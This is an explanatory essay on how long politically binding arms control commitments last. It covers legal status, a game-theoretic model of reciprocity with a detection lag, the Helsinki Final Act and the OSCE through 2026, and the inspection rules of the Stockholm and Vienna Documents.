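# How long non-binding arms control commitments last, and what this suggests for AI pledges

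## What a politically binding commitment is, and why it might be kept

Arms control is the effort by states to limit weapons and military activity, either by agreement or by each side holding back as long as the other does. Its best-known form is the treaty, which binds under international law and usually needs a legislature's approval. But much of arms control consists of commitments that are not legally binding, such as joint declarations, export guidelines, rules for announcing military exercises, and halts to weapons tests. Governments expect one another to keep these promises but have no legal claim when one of them doesn't. Some have held for decades, while others ended within months. Many government and company pledges about artificial intelligence now take a similar form, and these earlier commitments are among the few sources of evidence on how they might fare.

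A *politically binding commitment* is a promise that states make to each other and expect each other to keep, but breaking it gives the other states no legal claim. For example, the participants in the 1986 Stockholm conference on military confidence-building in Europe wrote in paragraph 101 of their document that its measures were "politically binding" (Kartchner and Pitman 2002, *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*).

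### The line between a treaty and a political promise

Some treaties are vague and some political promises are exact, and *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Schachter, 1977) gives examples of both. Treaties of friendship or cultural cooperation often state common aims in very broad language, yet nobody doubts that they are legally binding. In the "gentlemen's agreement" of 1908 between the United States and Japan, Japan agreed to curb the emigration of its labourers to the United States, on the understanding that the United States would not pass laws that singled out Japanese people for exclusion. The terms were definite and the agreement lasted nearly two decades, though it probably never had legal force.

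An agreement is legally binding only if the parties intend to create legal rights and obligations. Their intention is often hard to establish, because governments dislike stating in a text that it lacks legal force. Lawyers therefore look at whether the states registered the text with the United Nations (the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contains a clause ruling this out), whether they printed it among their treaties, and how they described it to their parliaments. No single sign is conclusive. The US State Department published the Yalta agreement of 1945 in its series of executive agreements, told Japan in 1956 that it was only a statement of common purposes, and still listed it among treaties in force in 1963. A Soviet delegate maintained in 1969 that Yalta had created rights and obligations.

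The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to clarify international law, has now taken up the question of how to tell whether an agreement is legally binding. In June 2026, Fife presented five draft conclusions as chair of its drafting committee (*Non-legally binding international agreements*, 2026). Under these, the test is still what the parties intended. A clause stating that the agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient". The committee chose "normally" because other provisions might contradict the clause. The harder cases are texts that don't say whether they are binding. For these, the reader has to weigh all the elements together, case by case, and a label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the matter. The committee left the list of indicators for such texts to a later session.

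The political scientist Lipson (1991) says in a note to *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* that the law treats virtually all international commitments as binding, whatever their form. This is hard to reconcile with the state practice that Schachter describes, and the Commission's drafts assume the opposite. Still, the line between political and legal commitments is not always clear. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's unilateral statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests could bind it. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), both former US government lawyers on arms control, warn in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control* that a court might well find a commitment legally binding even if the parties had called it political.

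### What remains without a legal claim

For Schachter, "non-binding" means only that a state harmed by a breach cannot claim reparation or go to court over it. He bases this on practice. States had made a fair number of non-binding agreements by 1977, and he found no sign that any state had treated non-performance as a ground for reparation. The law might instead have treated such an agreement like a contract that either side can end at will, with compensation due for a breach before it ends.

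A political commitment can constrain a state even though it is not legally binding. In 1975, Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, told the Senate that certain American undertakings over the Sinai were not binding commitments, but that the United States was still not morally or politically free to ignore them. He added that they engaged American good faith only as long as the circumstances behind them continued. Political promises often carry a similar condition, even if it is unwritten.

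Schachter describes two ways in which such a promise still works. One is internal to the state, where the commitment becomes an instruction to officials and, if necessary, a reason to change laws or administrative practice. If a government has joined a gentlemen's agreement on the distribution of seats at the United Nations, its delegate there votes accordingly, though she faces no sanction if she doesn't. This effect probably matters more than it first seems to, because officials tend to keep following an instruction until someone decides to withdraw it.

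The other effect is external. A state that makes a commitment to other states accepts that the subject is no longer its business alone. The others may then ask questions and object, even about matters that were once purely domestic, and each objection reinforces the idea that a commitment exists. Isolated violations do not end the expectation of compliance, but when non-observance becomes so widespread that it amounts to rejection, the agreement has ended, even without an announcement.

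Treaties and political commitments also differ less than the word "binding" suggests. Kartchner and Pitman observe that few treaties contain specific remedies for violations. They list the ways states can respond to a breach, including withdrawal, sanctions, rebuilding the weapons they had given up and, at the extreme, war. A state can respond in most of the same ways when its partner breaks a political promise. A treaty adds a legal claim, which states can seldom enforce. It also puts more of a nation's reputation at stake, which may matter more than the legal claim.

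### Why governments choose the lighter form

Reputation is central to Lipson's explanation. States use treaties to make a promise credible by openly putting their good name behind it. They choose an informal agreement when they want to make a less visible pledge, avoid a fight over ratification, bargain quickly or quietly, or stay free to modify or even renounce the agreement later. States also use informal agreements for major issues, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On Lipson's reading, that settlement included an unpublished American assurance about removing missiles from Turkey.

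Speed is the easiest of these advantages to document. Lipson cites figures from Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency in the 1980s. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to negotiate, the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than three, and the first strategic arms agreement of 1972 more than two. Its successor, SALT II, took seven years and then failed to win ratification. By 1997 a whole queue of treaties stood before the legislatures in Washington and Moscow. Bunn and Rhinelander set out three ways round the queue:

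- *Reciprocal unilateral measures*: a state announces a step on its own and a rival answers with a step of its own, without a joint text.
- Political commitments, which may be written and signed.
- Executive agreements, which do bind in law but which a president can conclude without the legislature's consent, or with ordinary legislation in place of a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

Domestic law limits the choice between a treaty and a political commitment. A 1961 US statute forbids the executive to "obligate" the country to make militarily significant cuts to its forces except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the parallel withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 were lawful because they did not obligate the United States, but add that either side could change its mind more easily for the same reason. Kartchner and Pitman, who also consider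 legislation from the 1990s, think the law left a president little room for informal cuts without some approval from Congress.

Treaties also tend to demand equal limits on comparable weapons, and Kartchner and Pitman report the argument that informal arrangements cope better with forces that differ in kind. Slides on the Council of Europe's website give fast-moving technology as another reason to prefer a non-binding text. They also make the more basic point that when both sides must repeatedly carry out their commitments, each side's performance may be enough incentive for the other, so legal enforcement may be unnecessary.

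Political commitments also have drawbacks. A government can drop a political promise more easily than a treaty when its country's politics change. Vague wording lets the parties interpret the terms differently, often with no channel for settling the dispute. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose soft law or leave out monitoring, because international law already offers few means of enforcement and these choices make their promises even less believable.

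### How a promise can hold without a court

In a simple model, two states decide in each period whether to keep a limit or cheat on it. A state gains R when both keep the limit, T when it cheats and the other doesn't, and P when both cheat. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state does worst when it keeps the limit and the other cheats. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would have preferred R. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

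If the states meet repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose that each holds back until it discovers a breach and from then on never holds back again. Suppose also that a breach comes to light only after k periods. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. Lasting restraint is then worth R/(1 − d). Cheating yields T for k periods and P for ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

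d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A state that would be caught after one period keeps its promise if d is 0.5 or more. If discovery takes four periods, d has to be at least about 0.84. The table also gives the threshold for a state that gains less from the deal (R = 2).

| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest d if R = 3 | Lowest d if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
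| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

One can read d partly as patience and partly as the chance that the arrangement will still matter next period. If a period is a year and a government sees a one-in-five chance each year that the whole arrangement will become irrelevant, its d is at most 0.8. With the payoffs in the middle column, that government can keep a promise if a breach would be discovered within a year, but will break it if a breach would stay hidden for four years.

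Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time, with a detection lag in place of k. He notes that if states could detect and answer a breach at once, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem. Power also matters in his version, because a state that loses little when cooperation fails (a high P in the notation above) has less reason to put up with a deal that favours the other side. In the worked example, raising P from 1 to 2 lifts the one-period threshold from 0.5 to 0.67.

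Legal status is not part of the condition, but a treaty could still help satisfy it. Ratification might lower T by making cheating more damaging to a party's reputation, and an inspection clause might shorten k. A political promise can have some of the same effects, and even a treaty is at risk if detection is slow and the temptation to cheat is large.

Fearon also argues that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. They can hold out for ever, or concede anything and sign with no intention of complying. Serious arrangements therefore tend to come from areas where monitoring and enforcement already looked feasible, so their survival is weaker evidence than it seems of what the same kind of arrangement would achieve on a harder problem.

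In his model, the more states value the future, the easier an agreement is to enforce, but the more each state gains by holding out for better terms at the start. As discounting falls towards zero, the expected delay in reaching agreement grows without limit. Politically binding commitments may appeal to governments partly because a government that can leave easily has less reason to fight over every clause. This last point goes beyond the model, which does not include a right of exit.

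### What the model leaves out

This model treats a state as a single player with fixed preferences, but real governments change, and a new one may value the promise differently or not at all. The 1908 agreement ended in 1924, when the US Congress passed the kind of discriminatory immigration law that Japan had bargained to prevent. A change of leader can also end the punishment for a breach. McGillivray and Smith (2000) study strategies that punish a particular leader rather than the country, so relations can recover once that leader leaves office.

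The model also has only two players. With thirty or forty participants, it is unclear who should punish a violation. A state that responds by dropping its own restraint harms all those that kept their word, and each participant may prefer to leave the punishment to others. A rival that never made the promise can also make it harder for the participants to keep theirs.

The model also assumes that any violation a party detects is real. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as a separate condition for reciprocity to work, and informal promises often make this difficult. Lipson gives the example of the American and Israeli intelligence services, which share information but also do some spying on each other. The two governments have signed informal accords since 1951 to set limits, but it can still be hard to tell a serious violation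 from ordinary cheating. Under the unforgiving strategy described above, one false alarm ends cooperation permanently. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each year, an arrangement that nobody violates would last twenty years on average.

Finally, each state in the model knows what the other wants. Verdier argues in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that partners in informal agreements have trouble finding this out. A government that goes through a long negotiation and a ratification fight shows by its effort that it means to cooperate. Informal agreements appeal to governments largely because they avoid that effort, but this also means governments lose a way to signal their intentions.

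### Three measures of durability, and four features

A commitment can last in three senses: it still formally exists, its participants still follow it, or it still changes what they do. A text may remain in place long after its signatories have stopped observing it, and a state may comply fully with a limit it would have stayed within anyway. Kartchner and Pitman, for instance, report a widespread belief around 2002 that Russia's nuclear arsenal would go on shrinking with or without new agreements. If that was right, Russia could have complied fully with a ceiling on its arsenal even though the ceiling had no effect. The third sense is the most important and the hardest to assess, because it requires judging what a government would have done had it made no promise.

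A *lapse* is the end of a commitment, whether by announcement, open breach or general disuse. Lapses through disuse are the hardest to put a date on, because usually no government has an interest in declaring them.

Four features recur in accounts of why such promises hold.

| Feature | What it is | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each side keeps its promise on the condition, stated or understood, that the other does | A state that cheats stands to lose the restraint from which it benefits |
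| Review meeting | A scheduled meeting at which participants examine how they have carried out the commitments | Governments know in advance when others will question them |
| Verification | The means by which others can check whether a state keeps its promise, such as inspections, data exchange or sensors | Breaches come to light sooner, and an innocent state can clear itself |
| Secretariat | A permanent staff that serves an arrangement between meetings | Somebody keeps the records and the contacts going when governments change or lose interest |

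A state can sometimes verify a promise without the other side's consent. *National technical means*, which are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other remote sensors, can make a promise checkable even when its text does not mention inspection. In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) coded nearly 200 treaties to study how states organise information about performance, and regards a lack of it as a frequent and major barrier to cooperation.

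A feature can also exist in name but do little. The founders of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, gave its secretariat an enforcement section and expected the secretariat to act as an operating arm of the members. According to Lipson, the section had in effect gone by 1964 and formally disappeared in 1966. The secretariat survived but could not make any member keep to its production quota.

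## The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) in Helsinki. The signatories were the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European country except Albania and Andorra. The Final Act covers far more than weapons, but most later political commitments on military activity in Europe grew out of it. It is also an unusually long test of what a promise without legal force can do, because the same commitments have now been in place through a decade of hostile relations, a decade of friendly relations and a major war.

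### The bargain

The Soviet Union first proposed such a document in 1954. According to *The Helsinki Process* (2024), a short history by staff of the US government's Helsinki Commission, Moscow mainly wanted a substitute for a Second World War peace treaty that would confirm the new borders and the communist hold on eastern Europe. Moscow also hoped to separate the United States from its allies. Its original proposal left out the United States and Canada, which was a major reason the West rejected it.

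By the early 1970s tensions between East and West had eased. West Germany had opened up to its eastern neighbours, and the four powers in charge of Berlin had reached an agreement on access to the city. Western governments now saw some advantage in a conference, provided that it advanced humanitarian concerns, dealt with their security worries and did not formally recognise the division of Europe. They also wanted talks on cutting conventional (non-nuclear) forces, of which the Soviet Union had more. Those talks opened in Vienna in 1973.

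A treaty on frontiers would have come close to the formal recognition that the West refused to give, so the two sides settled on a politically binding text. In its closing pages, the states asked Finland to send the Final Act to the UN Secretary-General for circulation and added that it was "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter. Under that article, a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice, so the signatories were ruling out a lawsuit. They did promise, in the last of their ten principles, to "pay due regard to and implement" what they had signed.

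The signatories also agreed that each government would publish the full text and make it known as widely as possible. The Soviet press printed it, so Soviet citizens could own an official copy of what their government had promised.

During the negotiations, delegates dropped their proposals into a separate basket for each field, and the chapters of the Final Act have been known as baskets ever since. Bond (2025), in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*, describes their contents:

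- The security basket has ten principles for relations between states, among them the inviolability of frontiers, non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights. It also has some military confidence-building measures, chiefly advance notice of large exercises.
- The economic basket covers trade, science, technology and the environment. The states agreed to lower trade barriers and improve conditions for foreign business representatives.
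- The humanitarian basket deals with people and information. Governments agreed, for example, to "favourably consider" requests to visit relatives abroad, and to make work easier for foreign journalists.

The principles support competing positions. Moscow could cite the inviolability of frontiers and non-intervention, while Western governments could cite human rights and the right of every state to choose its own alliances and to change frontiers peacefully by agreement. Many people in the West thought at the time that the Soviet Union had won, since it got its borders accepted in return for unenforceable promises on human rights. US President Gerald Ford drew heavy criticism at home for signing.

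### Three review meetings

The signatories set up no court and no permanent staff. They agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to examine how they had carried out the Final Act. After that, the process continued only because each meeting ended with an agreement to hold another. All decisions needed consensus, so any one government could have stopped the process.

The Belgrade meeting ran from October 1977 to March 1978. Arthur Goldberg, a former US Supreme Court justice who led the American delegation, raised the cases of individual Soviet prisoners by name. The Soviet delegation objected that this was interference in internal affairs. The participants argued about non-compliance and then adopted a brief closing document with no new commitments, but they agreed to meet again in Madrid.

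The Madrid meeting lasted from November 1980 to September 1983, in much worse conditions. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, and Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner a few days before the meeting closed. The debate became even franker. The states adopted some new commitments, but the Helsinki Commission judged that these added only marginally to the old ones. Their more useful decision was to schedule a series of smaller meetings, each on a particular subject, balanced between the baskets. Stockholm would host a conference on military confidence-building, Ottawa a meeting on human rights, Budapest one on culture, and Bern one on contacts between people.

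Only one of these four smaller meetings produced an agreement. In September 1986 the Stockholm conference agreed to allow inspections of military activity on the ground. When the third review meeting opened in Vienna that November, Western and neutral governments could therefore argue that there had been more progress on security than on human rights, and that human rights had to catch up.

By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. His government wanted new negotiations on conventional forces and a human rights conference in Moscow, both of which required the other participants' consent. Western delegations withheld it while they pressed for the release of political prisoners and for freer emigration. The meeting ended in January 1989 with an agreement to open new talks on conventional forces and on confidence-building, and to hold human rights conferences in Paris (1989), Copenhagen (1990)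 and Moscow (1991).

This reciprocity was unusual because a Western government could respond to a breach in one basket by refusing its consent to something in another. It would have gained nothing by imprisoning its own critics when Moscow imprisoned Soviet ones. The consensus rule gave each government the power to refuse, and the Soviet Union stood to lose from a refusal because it wanted security talks.

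The linkage also gave both sides a reason to stay in the process during bad years. If they had walked out, Moscow would have lost its route to negotiations on European security, and the West would have lost the only forum in which all of these states faced one another over human rights. Neutral countries, which had no bloc to defend, helped draft compromises when the two sides were barely talking. However, the threat of refusal had little effect while the Soviet leadership wanted little from the West, which largely explains why the Belgrade and Madrid meetings yielded so little.

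### The people who did the monitoring

Review meetings need information about compliance, but the Final Act provided for no inspectors. Satellites, which can count tanks, cannot establish whether an official has refused someone an exit visa because of her religion. Private citizens gathered this information instead, and suffered greatly for it.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. People brought it accounts of arrests, psychiatric confinement, religious persecution and refused emigration. The group checked what it could, wrote up the cases in numbered documents that cited the relevant passages of the Final Act, and passed these to foreign embassies and journalists. Western radio stations broadcast some of them back into the Soviet Union. Similar groups formed within a year in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia the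 signatories of Charter 77 also appealed to the Final Act.

Members of the US Congress who visited the Soviet Union met some of these activists and concluded that the United States needed an agency to defend them and use their findings. In June 1976 Congress created the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission. The State Department under Henry Kissinger opposed it because it gave Congress more influence over foreign policy and gave human rights more weight in relations with the Soviet Union. The Commission still exists, with nine senators, nine representatives and one official each from the Departments of State, Defense and Commerce. In 1978 a group of private Americans led by the publisher Robert Bernstein founded Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch.

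The Moscow group could now receive evidence from a Soviet province and pass it to Washington or New York, and delegates could then use it in speeches in Belgrade or Madrid. This exposed breaches sooner and in more detail than diplomats alone would have.

The Soviet authorities responded by arresting the monitors. The KGB detained Orlov in February 1977, eight months before the Belgrade meeting, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Anatoly Shcharansky, another founding member, received thirteen years. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still free in the country, and they announced that it would stop its work. Several members of the Ukrainian group died in custody. Anatoly Marchenko, a founder of the Moscow group, died in prison in December 1986 after a long hunger strike, while delegates were meeting in Vienna.

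The arrests show how little the Final Act protected the people who relied on it. They were also breaches that Western delegations could easily document, because the prisoners' offence was writing about compliance with a text their own government had published.

### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

Two historical studies make the main case that it did. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that communist governments accepted human rights language because they wanted the legitimacy the agreement brought, and then could not control how people used it. Activists in the East organised around the promises and, with allies in the West, pushed human rights up the agenda of Western governments. Repression then did communist governments more harm abroad and became harder to justify at home. The historian Sarah Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the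 End of the Cold War* (2011), argues that this network of activists, politicians and diplomats kept human rights on the agenda of East–West diplomacy until Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, had to deal with the subject.

The opposing view is that the Final Act was not a strong constraint, because human rights conditions worsened for most of the decade after it was signed. Bond calls the review meetings of that decade unproductive and writes that the communist bloc took its commitments on human rights and democracy seriously only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The Helsinki Commission, which has good reason to view the process favorably, also describes a severe decline in Soviet and East European human rights performance during those years, with much lower emigration.

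The dates are strong evidence against any claim that the Act made the Soviet government comply before 1985. They are weaker evidence against Thomas and Snyder, whose argument is mostly about how a record of broken promises built up and who used it. When Gorbachev wanted an agreement, he faced specific demands about named prisoners, exit visas and the jamming of foreign radio, and Soviet concessions during the Vienna meeting closely matched them. A leader who only wanted to improve his country's image could have chosen other, easier gestures. Even Bond, who criticizes the early reviews, holds that the Final Act played a key role in ending the Cold War.

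The larger claim, that the Act helped to bring down communist governments, is harder to support. Economic decline, the strikes that produced the Solidarity trade union in Poland, and Moscow's decision not to send troops in 1989 are also strong explanations, and we can't know how the 1980s would have gone without the Final Act. Kissinger lent the claim some support at a 2005 Helsinki Commission event, when he admitted that he had not originally expected the provisions to have the scope and impact they later developed. The most defensible reading is that the Final Act strongly affected what Western governments and Soviet citizens asked for once the opening of the late 1980s came, but did not create that opening.

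### From conference to organisation

At a 1990 summit in Paris, the participants began to turn the series of meetings into a permanent body. By 1995, when they renamed it the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), it had a secretariat in Vienna, a Permanent Council of all participating states and a chair that passes to a different country each year. It also had specialised offices, including one in Warsaw that observes elections. The number of participants rose to 57 as new states emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia and others joined.

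The states also expanded their commitments. In Moscow in October 1991, they declared "categorically and irrevocably" that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of all participants and not exclusively an internal affair, a position the Soviet Union had resisted since the Belgrade meeting. They also created procedures that do not need consensus, such as letting groups of states appoint an expert to investigate serious threats to human rights.

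With a staff and a budget, the organisation could run field missions, and it has run them in 20 states. According to Bond, the Kosovo mission had more than 2,500 employees in 2000 and trained the local police. A team in Chechnya with six international staff helped broker the accord that ended the first Chechen war in 1996.

Such work depended on the host government, and Russia under Vladimir Putin came to see the missions as a tool against it and its neighbours. Russia shut down the Chechnya mission during the second war there. It encouraged Belarus to close the OSCE office in Minsk in 2002 and ensured that the mission in Georgia closed after the 2008 invasion. In 2007 Putin called the OSCE a "vulgar instrument" of other countries' foreign policy and returned to the Soviet position on interference.

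Bond puts the primary responsibility on Russia but thinks its complaints of double standards had some basis. NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 hardly respected the Helsinki principles, even if it was morally justified. Britain and Ireland kept the OSCE out of Northern Ireland, and the European Union shielded its members and candidates from most OSCE scrutiny. The reviews of the 1970s and 1980s had at least applied to both sides of a divided Europe, and states have little reason to value reviews in which another group does nearly all the examining.

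### War and the consensus rule

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 violated the most basic Helsinki principles. The OSCE had to evacuate the monitors it had kept in Ukraine since 2014, and Russian-backed authorities imprisoned some of the OSCE's local staff. In July 2026 the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, was still calling on Moscow to release three of them, as Swissinfo's *OSCE essential for European security* (2026) reports.

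Russia stayed in the OSCE, where the consensus rule gave it more influence than it would have had outside. The states last adopted a regular budget in 2021. For the next several years the organisation ran on monthly allotments at the 2021 level, which bought less as prices rose. *The Helsinki + 50 Commemoration* (Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet, 2025) describes how donor states paid for a separate programme for Ukraine from November 2022, outside the regular budget. In 2025 Finland, then in the chair, launched a voluntary fund, to which 18 countries had pledged more than €17 million by December, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025). Perrin de Brichambaut, who was OSCE Secretary General from 2005 to 2011, and Simonet, who has also worked for the organisation, warn that such money cannot replace a common budget. It comes largely from European Union members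 and makes the OSCE look more like a club of like-minded states, when its purpose is to bring together states that disagree.

Senior posts were subject to the same veto and sometimes stood empty for months, but in December 2024 the states appointed a new Secretary General and the heads of the three specialised offices. At talks on reform in August 2025, most participants favoured limiting the consensus rule for administrative matters such as the budget. Russia objected to any change, and the states can change the rule only by consensus.

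The OSCE states ended their budget deadlock in March 2026. Much of the pressure came from the United States, which had threatened to withdraw unless the OSCE made deep cuts and returned to its core tasks, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026). The states agreed on €123.1 million for the year, 10.9 percent less than in 2021, and more than 100 of about 2,000 employees had to leave. Russia still owed almost €22 million at the end of 2025, according to Ukraine's mission in Vienna, cited in LB.ua's *В ОБСЄ вперше за п'ять років погодили річний бюджет* (2026). That is more than a sixth of the new annual budget.

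In November 2026 the states also adopted a budget for 2027, of almost the same size. Russia's representative said he agreed because the drafters had taken Russia's comments into account and because spending on the "humanitarian institutions", whose political activities Moscow criticises, would stay at the 2026 level (TASS, *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget*, 2026). The states could reach consensus again, but partly by holding down funding for offices that examine whether governments keep their commitments.

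The organisation still had no chair for 2027, although Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway had applied. Russia routinely blocks members of NATO, Turkey rejects Cyprus, and the European Union rejects Georgia, as Infobae's *El consejo ministerial de la OSCE se cierra sin acuerdo* (2026) explains. Switzerland, the chair for 2026, proposed choosing chairs for several years at once, starting with Azerbaijan, but could not win enough support. The annual ministerial meeting in Lugano ended on 4 December without an agreement, and the participants planned to continue talks in Vienna the following week. A senior Swiss official warned that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no decisions and no dialogue.

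The United States, Russia, Britain and France did not send their foreign ministers to Lugano, and Cassis took this as a sign that some countries no longer found the OSCE relevant enough or were waiting for a better moment, according to Report's *OSCE crisis reflects wider decline in multilateral diplomacy, Cassis says* (2026).

A permanent secretariat has had both benefits and drawbacks. It kept experienced people and working contacts in place through years when ministers could agree on almost nothing. But it needs a budget, a head and a chair, and any participant can block each of these whenever it comes up for agreement. The conference of the 1970s had no staff whose funding could be blocked, and participants needed to agree only on the date and place of the next meeting.

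### How durable has it been?

The Final Act is formally intact after 51 years. It has no expiry date, and the states that succeeded the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia took on its commitments when they joined. Even governments at odds with its content still appeal to it. Perrin de Brichambaut and Simonet note that before the anniversary in 2025, a deputy foreign minister of Belarus called for a return to its principles "as the foundation for a common future". The commitments would also remain if the dispute over the chair paralysed the OSCE, since they do not depend on the organisation to exist.

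Compliance has risen and fallen with politics. Communist governments ignored much of the humanitarian basket until the mid-1980s, came much closer to observing it by the end of the decade, and gave way to governments that mostly accepted it in the 1990s. Russia now openly breaks the principles on force and frontiers and, according to Bond, refuses inspections of its military activity. Many other participants still observe most of what they promised, so the commitment has not lapsed by the test of general disuse. But its central promise, the security of borders, has failed in the most important case, Russia's.

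The Final Act probably influenced governments most between 1986 and 1991, when a Soviet leadership that wanted agreements was confronted with a detailed record of its broken promises. There is little sign that it restrains Russia today, but other governments still use it to explain what they would refuse to accept in a settlement over Ukraine. Mediafax's *România cere o pace durabilă în Ucraina, la OSCE* (2026) reports that Romania's foreign minister reminded the meeting in Lugano that Russia, too, had pledged to respect borders, and said that nobody had a veto over the principles. Western delegates made similar arguments in Belgrade in 1977, and it took about a decade and a new leader in Moscow for them to have much effect.

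## The Stockholm and Vienna Documents

The Final Act provided no inspectors for its human rights promises or, at first, for its military ones. In the Stockholm Document of 1986 and the Vienna Document that replaced it from 1990, the same states agreed to let foreign officers enter their territory at short notice to inspect their troops. Neither document is a treaty, but governments inspected one another under them for more than three decades.

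### From notices to inspections

The first measures came from the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Final Act. Governments were to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, and could choose to announce smaller ones and invite observers. In the Soviet Union, the rules covered only a strip of territory 250 kilometres deep. No state had the right to check whether another state's announcements were true or whether it had left any out.

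The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 with a mandate to agree on militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable measures that would apply as far east as the Urals. The historical introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* describes eighteen months of argument over what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted specific rules. A substantive agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspections on its territory.

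The last dispute was over how large a military exercise had to be before governments must announce it. NATO wanted low thresholds, so that more exercises would be announced, but it accepted higher ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. NATO's military advisers did not think the concession would make much practical difference. The delegates had to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the text on 22 September.

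From 1987, governments had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers from every participating state if it involved at least 17,000 troops. Lower thresholds applied to parachute drops and amphibious landings. Each November, governments also exchanged a calendar of the following year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had also announced it a year before that calendar was due. These were the only outright prohibitions, and a government could comply with them by planning far enough ahead.

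### One inspection, from request to report

Suppose that one state suspects a neighbour of holding a large exercise without having announced it. Under the Stockholm rules, an inspection would run as follows:

1. The first state sends a request that gives its reasons, the coordinates of the area it wants to see, its preferred point of entry, and whether its team will travel by land, air or both. All the other participants receive a copy.
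2. The neighbour has 24 hours to reply, and the reply must be yes. It may dispute the reasons, but the dispute cannot delay the inspection.
3. Within 36 hours of the request, the neighbour must let the team into the country. The team has at most four inspectors, who enjoy diplomatic immunity.
4. The inspectors have 48 hours in the area. They can split into two groups and bring their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Officers of the host state go with them everywhere. The host can close off sensitive installations, but it may not use such closures to hide an exercise.
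5. The inspecting state writes a report and sends a copy to every participant.

Excluding travel to the area, this takes about three and a half days, a very short detection lag in Fearon's terms. If the neighbour is innocent, the state that suspected it soon gives all the other participants a written account. The first such inspection took place in August 1987, when American officers visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

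The right to inspect was limited. A state had to accept at most three inspections a year, and only one from any one country. Three 48-hour inspections gave foreign officers six days a year, even in a country as large as Russia. A state's allies could also use up its quota by inspecting it early in the year. The negotiators foresaw this, and the participants undertook not to use their alliances to get round the inspection system, in a chairman's statement printed with the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

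### What the Vienna Document added

The participants negotiated again in Vienna from March 1989 to November 1990 and produced the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990). They issued revised editions in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The largest change from Stockholm was that governments now had to describe their armed forces as well as their exercises. By 15 December each year, every government sends the others a list of its units, with their location, personnel and main weapons. They also exchange information on defence plans and military budgets.

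States check these lists through *evaluation visits*, in which a team goes to a named unit and compares what it finds with what the host reported. A state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it declares, up to 15 visits. An inspection, by contrast, covers an area and checks whether a notifiable exercise is taking place there.

| | Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) | OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) |
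|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days, from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observers | If the host wishes | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | None | 3 a year | 3 a year |
| Evaluation visits | None | None | Up to 15 a year |
| Yearly data on forces | None | None | Units, personnel, weapons, budgets |

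The Vienna Document also has a procedure for *unusual military activities*, meaning significant and unscheduled movements of troops away from their normal peacetime locations. Any participant worried by such a movement can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting with the other state or with all participants. The procedure does not oblige the other state to move its troops back. Austria used it in 1991, when the Yugoslav army was fighting in Slovenia, near the Austrian border.

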